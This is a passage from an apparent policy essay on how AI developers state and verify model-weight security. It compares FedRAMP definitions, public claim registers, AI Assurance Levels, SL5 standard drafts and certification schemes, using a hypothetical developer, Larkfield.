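The contractor must make sure that its provider has done all this, and can no longer rely on a salesperson's claim that the service is "equivalent." Summit 7's *FedRAMP Memo*, a page from a company that sells services to contractors, adds that the contractor approves the use of the provider and must report any compromise.

The definition is strict, perhaps too strict in places. A provider that misses one minor control does not count as equivalent, even if it is better defended overall than a competitor that meets them all. The National Law Review describes the memo as a powerful incentive to choose providers that already have FedRAMP's approval. Still, two people who read the memo will probably agree on whether a given provider qualifies, which was not true before.

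An agency that buys AI services could define "aligned with SL3" in the same way, but without the 100 per cent rule, because RAND did not intend its benchmarks as a compliance regime. A more suitable definition would require the developer to have compared its protection with every measure in the SL3 benchmark and listed each missing measure, along with what the developer does instead. Google, which aligns itself with RAND's goals rather than its benchmarks, would then need another phrase, such as "aims at the SL3 goal".

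The memo worked on contractors because the department was their customer and the word was already in their contracts. A definition that no customer insists on would have much less effect.

### A public register and reasons to withdraw a claim

Larkfield's short form includes a statement number, which is useful only if readers can look it up. FedRAMP's public Marketplace lists both certified providers and those still seeking certification, and FedRAMP says that making clear which is which is a priority. A weight-security register could hold the current statement, earlier versions and the date each of those ended. Keeping the earlier versions would let readers compare them and see when a company has narrowed its promise.

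Anthropic's roadmap has a dated log of this kind. One entry records that the company moved a deadline from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to concentrate on other security work, and another records a typing error in a date. This is good practice, but Anthropic decides what goes into the log and how to describe it. It called its May 2025 change to the insider footnote "a minor revision". A register run by someone else would have shown the old and new footnotes side by side.

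Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body run a public tracker listing each company's stated policies, its lead auditor and the auditor's recent conclusions. They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Each finding would name the conditions it depends on and the changes that require a new review. They warn auditors against overreacting to changes, and admit that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require a new review.

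For weight security, agreement may be easier to reach than for a model's behaviour. Developers change their software constantly, but they don't move weights to a new hosting company every week. Larkfield's statement could lapse on any of these events:

- the weights go to a new site or host;
- another group of people gets access;
- the company drops a measure it had listed;
- an intruder reaches a system that holds the weights;
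- the company changes its definition of an excluded group.

A lapse has to have consequences, or companies will leave the old claim on their websites. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* warns cloud providers that they will lose their certification if they don't adjust to the programme's new rules, which become mandatory on 1 January 2027. A register of voluntary statements could at least mark a lapsed claim "expired", give the reason, and leave the page up.

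### Levels that grade the audit

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system from outside, plus some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
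| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records and sample logs; interviews with staff | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus hardware samples and short-notice visits | Entirely new ways of cheating |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It estimates, very roughly, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. The two highest levels were not yet feasible when the paper was written.

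AALs are useful for the assessor field, because "an outsider has checked" can mean anything from two weeks reviewing some documents to years with access to every building. But like the Common Criteria EALs, AALs measure scrutiny, and people will read them as a measure of security. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. That company could then truthfully advertise an "AAL-3 audit".

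Auditors would also let companies fix problems before publishing results. This is good for security, but most published audits would then be favourable, and readers would come to treat the level as a grade the company had earned. The abbreviation AAL is also ambiguous, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, because an earlier author had already used "AI Assurance Level" for something quite different and AAL also stands for a scale of login security.

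Printing the conclusion next to the level would prevent most misuse. "AAL-2: one SL3 measure missing" is about as short as "AAL-2 audited" and much harder to stretch. Brundage and colleagues require the audit report to contain the level, the scope and the conclusions, so the auditor could use the contract to bar the company from quoting the level alone.

AAL-1 is also a poor fit for claims about weights. The auditor examines one system and relies on the company's own statements for much of the rest, but a thief will look for the worst-protected copy. Brundage and colleagues describe a company with a well-defended public service and exposed weight storage, where auditing only the service would seriously underestimate the risk. In Larkfield's statement, "independently verified" should therefore mean that the auditor had at least AAL-2 access.

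### Claims about states

No test can show that a company could keep its weights from a determined state attacker. Thiergart and colleagues, in their draft standard for SL5, describe an attacker comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of anything public and work for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. No security firm could imitate that. If a smaller team fails to steal the weights, the company has learned only that a team of that size could not steal them in the time it had.

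The claim "resistant to nation-states" is neither true nor informative, but the company can still report the test. It can write, "Eight people with an ordinary employee's login and plans of the building failed to extract dummy weights in ten weeks." That sentence is true and informative, and readers can compare it with a competitor's report of its own test.

Auditors can test some individual defences regardless of who the attacker is. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, and the draft standard calls for a physical limit that would hold even if other protections failed. An auditor can measure such a limit without guessing what a foreign intelligence service can do, though the result wouldn't cover someone who carries a disk out.

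Anyone citing the standard will need to quote it carefully. It was written for the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a project at the Institute for Security and Technology that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips. It states that SL5 needs many other controls, and it leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

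The developer also decides which of its models the standard covers, and its own security chief or site security manager accredits its buildings. A company might therefore say that it "meets the SL5 Standard" after choosing one model, approving its own building and doing none of the work that later versions will add, but it could not honestly claim SL5. In the draft, SL5 security "could plausibly thwart" such attackers, and a developer that cites the draft should keep the word "plausibly".

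Endorsement is also easy to overstate. The draft thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but notes that being listed does not mean a person endorses everything in the draft. A salesperson could still turn this into "the SL5 Standard, backed by OpenAI and Anthropic".

### Who would do the checking

No body currently certifies weight security. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower. She said that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated the levels publicly. A year and a half later, the public still has little more than such estimates and the companies' own accounts.

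Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of organising the work. The ratings are their own judgements, based on seven US security schemes, interviews and published research.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood that developers comply | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards for high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
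| Voluntary certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | None |

The industry body would come closest to the register described above. It would publicly list certified developers, suspend or decertify those that fell short, and publish the failures. But no body of the necessary size exists. Mitch and colleagues mention the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, as a possible starting point. They also found that comparable industry schemes, such as the one for payment cards, ultimately depend on powers that come from government. A body without such powers would have to shame its own members, which might deter some companies from joining.

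Mandatory standards would be harder to avoid, but officials can also overstate security when they write them. One illustrative requirement in the RAND report is to "prevent sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing the weights. According to a footnote, such standards would generally seek security consistent with SL3 and SL4. But RAND defines SL4 much more modestly, as a system that can probably stop most standard operations by leading states. A developer that passed an inspection against the quoted requirement could advertise more protection than RAND's definitions support.

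The European Union has tried naming the attacker both by number and in words. The third draft of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in March 2025, used RAND's SL3 goal as a minimum. The final text of July 2025 dropped the RAND level. Developers that sign the code instead define their own security goal, which specifies the attackers it is meant to stop and must include insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. This is an improvement in that readers no longer have to look up a number, but there is no longer a common standard because each developer writes its own goal. "Insider" can also be as unclear in these goals as it was in Anthropic's footnote.

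Illinois and California have approached the problem through auditing. Illinois's SB 315 concerns a duty to undergo audits, which addresses developers that would rather not hire an auditor. California's AB 1405 concerns a public register of AI auditors, which helps a customer check whether the firm named in the assessor field exists and who runs it. Under either measure, the customer would still not know what the auditor examined. The label "Audited by a registered auditor" would have the same defect, so Larkfield would still have to fill in the other seven fields.

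NIST is developing sets of security controls for AI systems, including model weights, as additions to its general catalogue. These may soon be a better entry for the benchmark field than RAND's lists, because an auditor could check them more easily.

Until a certifier exists, most statements will have to begin with "self-assessed". That is a weakness, as the LOGZONE and MORSECORP scores showed. The format is still of some use without a certifier, because a self-assessment that lists its gaps and exclusions gives a customer, a journalist or a former employee specific claims to contradict. Developers can also hire outsiders for part of the work now. Brundage and colleagues note that firms that test systems by attacking them are already well established.

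### If developers prefer to say nothing

A precise claim is easier to prove false than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer might advise Larkfield to delete its sentence about SL3 without replacing it. Customers would then know less, and a competitor that makes a vaguer claim might win the contract.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to say something about their weight security, but they can still be vague. The law also gives them some reason to be exact, because a narrow, true statement is easier to defend than a broad, arguable one. A company that has done little so far can describe the measures it intends to take as "planned".

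Saying nothing about weight security would be better than making some claims, because customers would then probably ask about it. A customer who reads "aligned with SL3" may think the question has been answered, and in Larkfield's case would never hear about the 40 engineers.

Buyers can ask for this information instead of waiting for developers to volunteer it. A bank or government department could include the eight fields as a form in its tender and state how it will interpret blanks. A blank assessor field would mean the claim counts as self-assessed, and a blank result field would mean it counts as planned. A supplier that leaves the exclusions field blank would be agreeing in writing that the claim excludes nobody, so Larkfield would probably fill in that field first.
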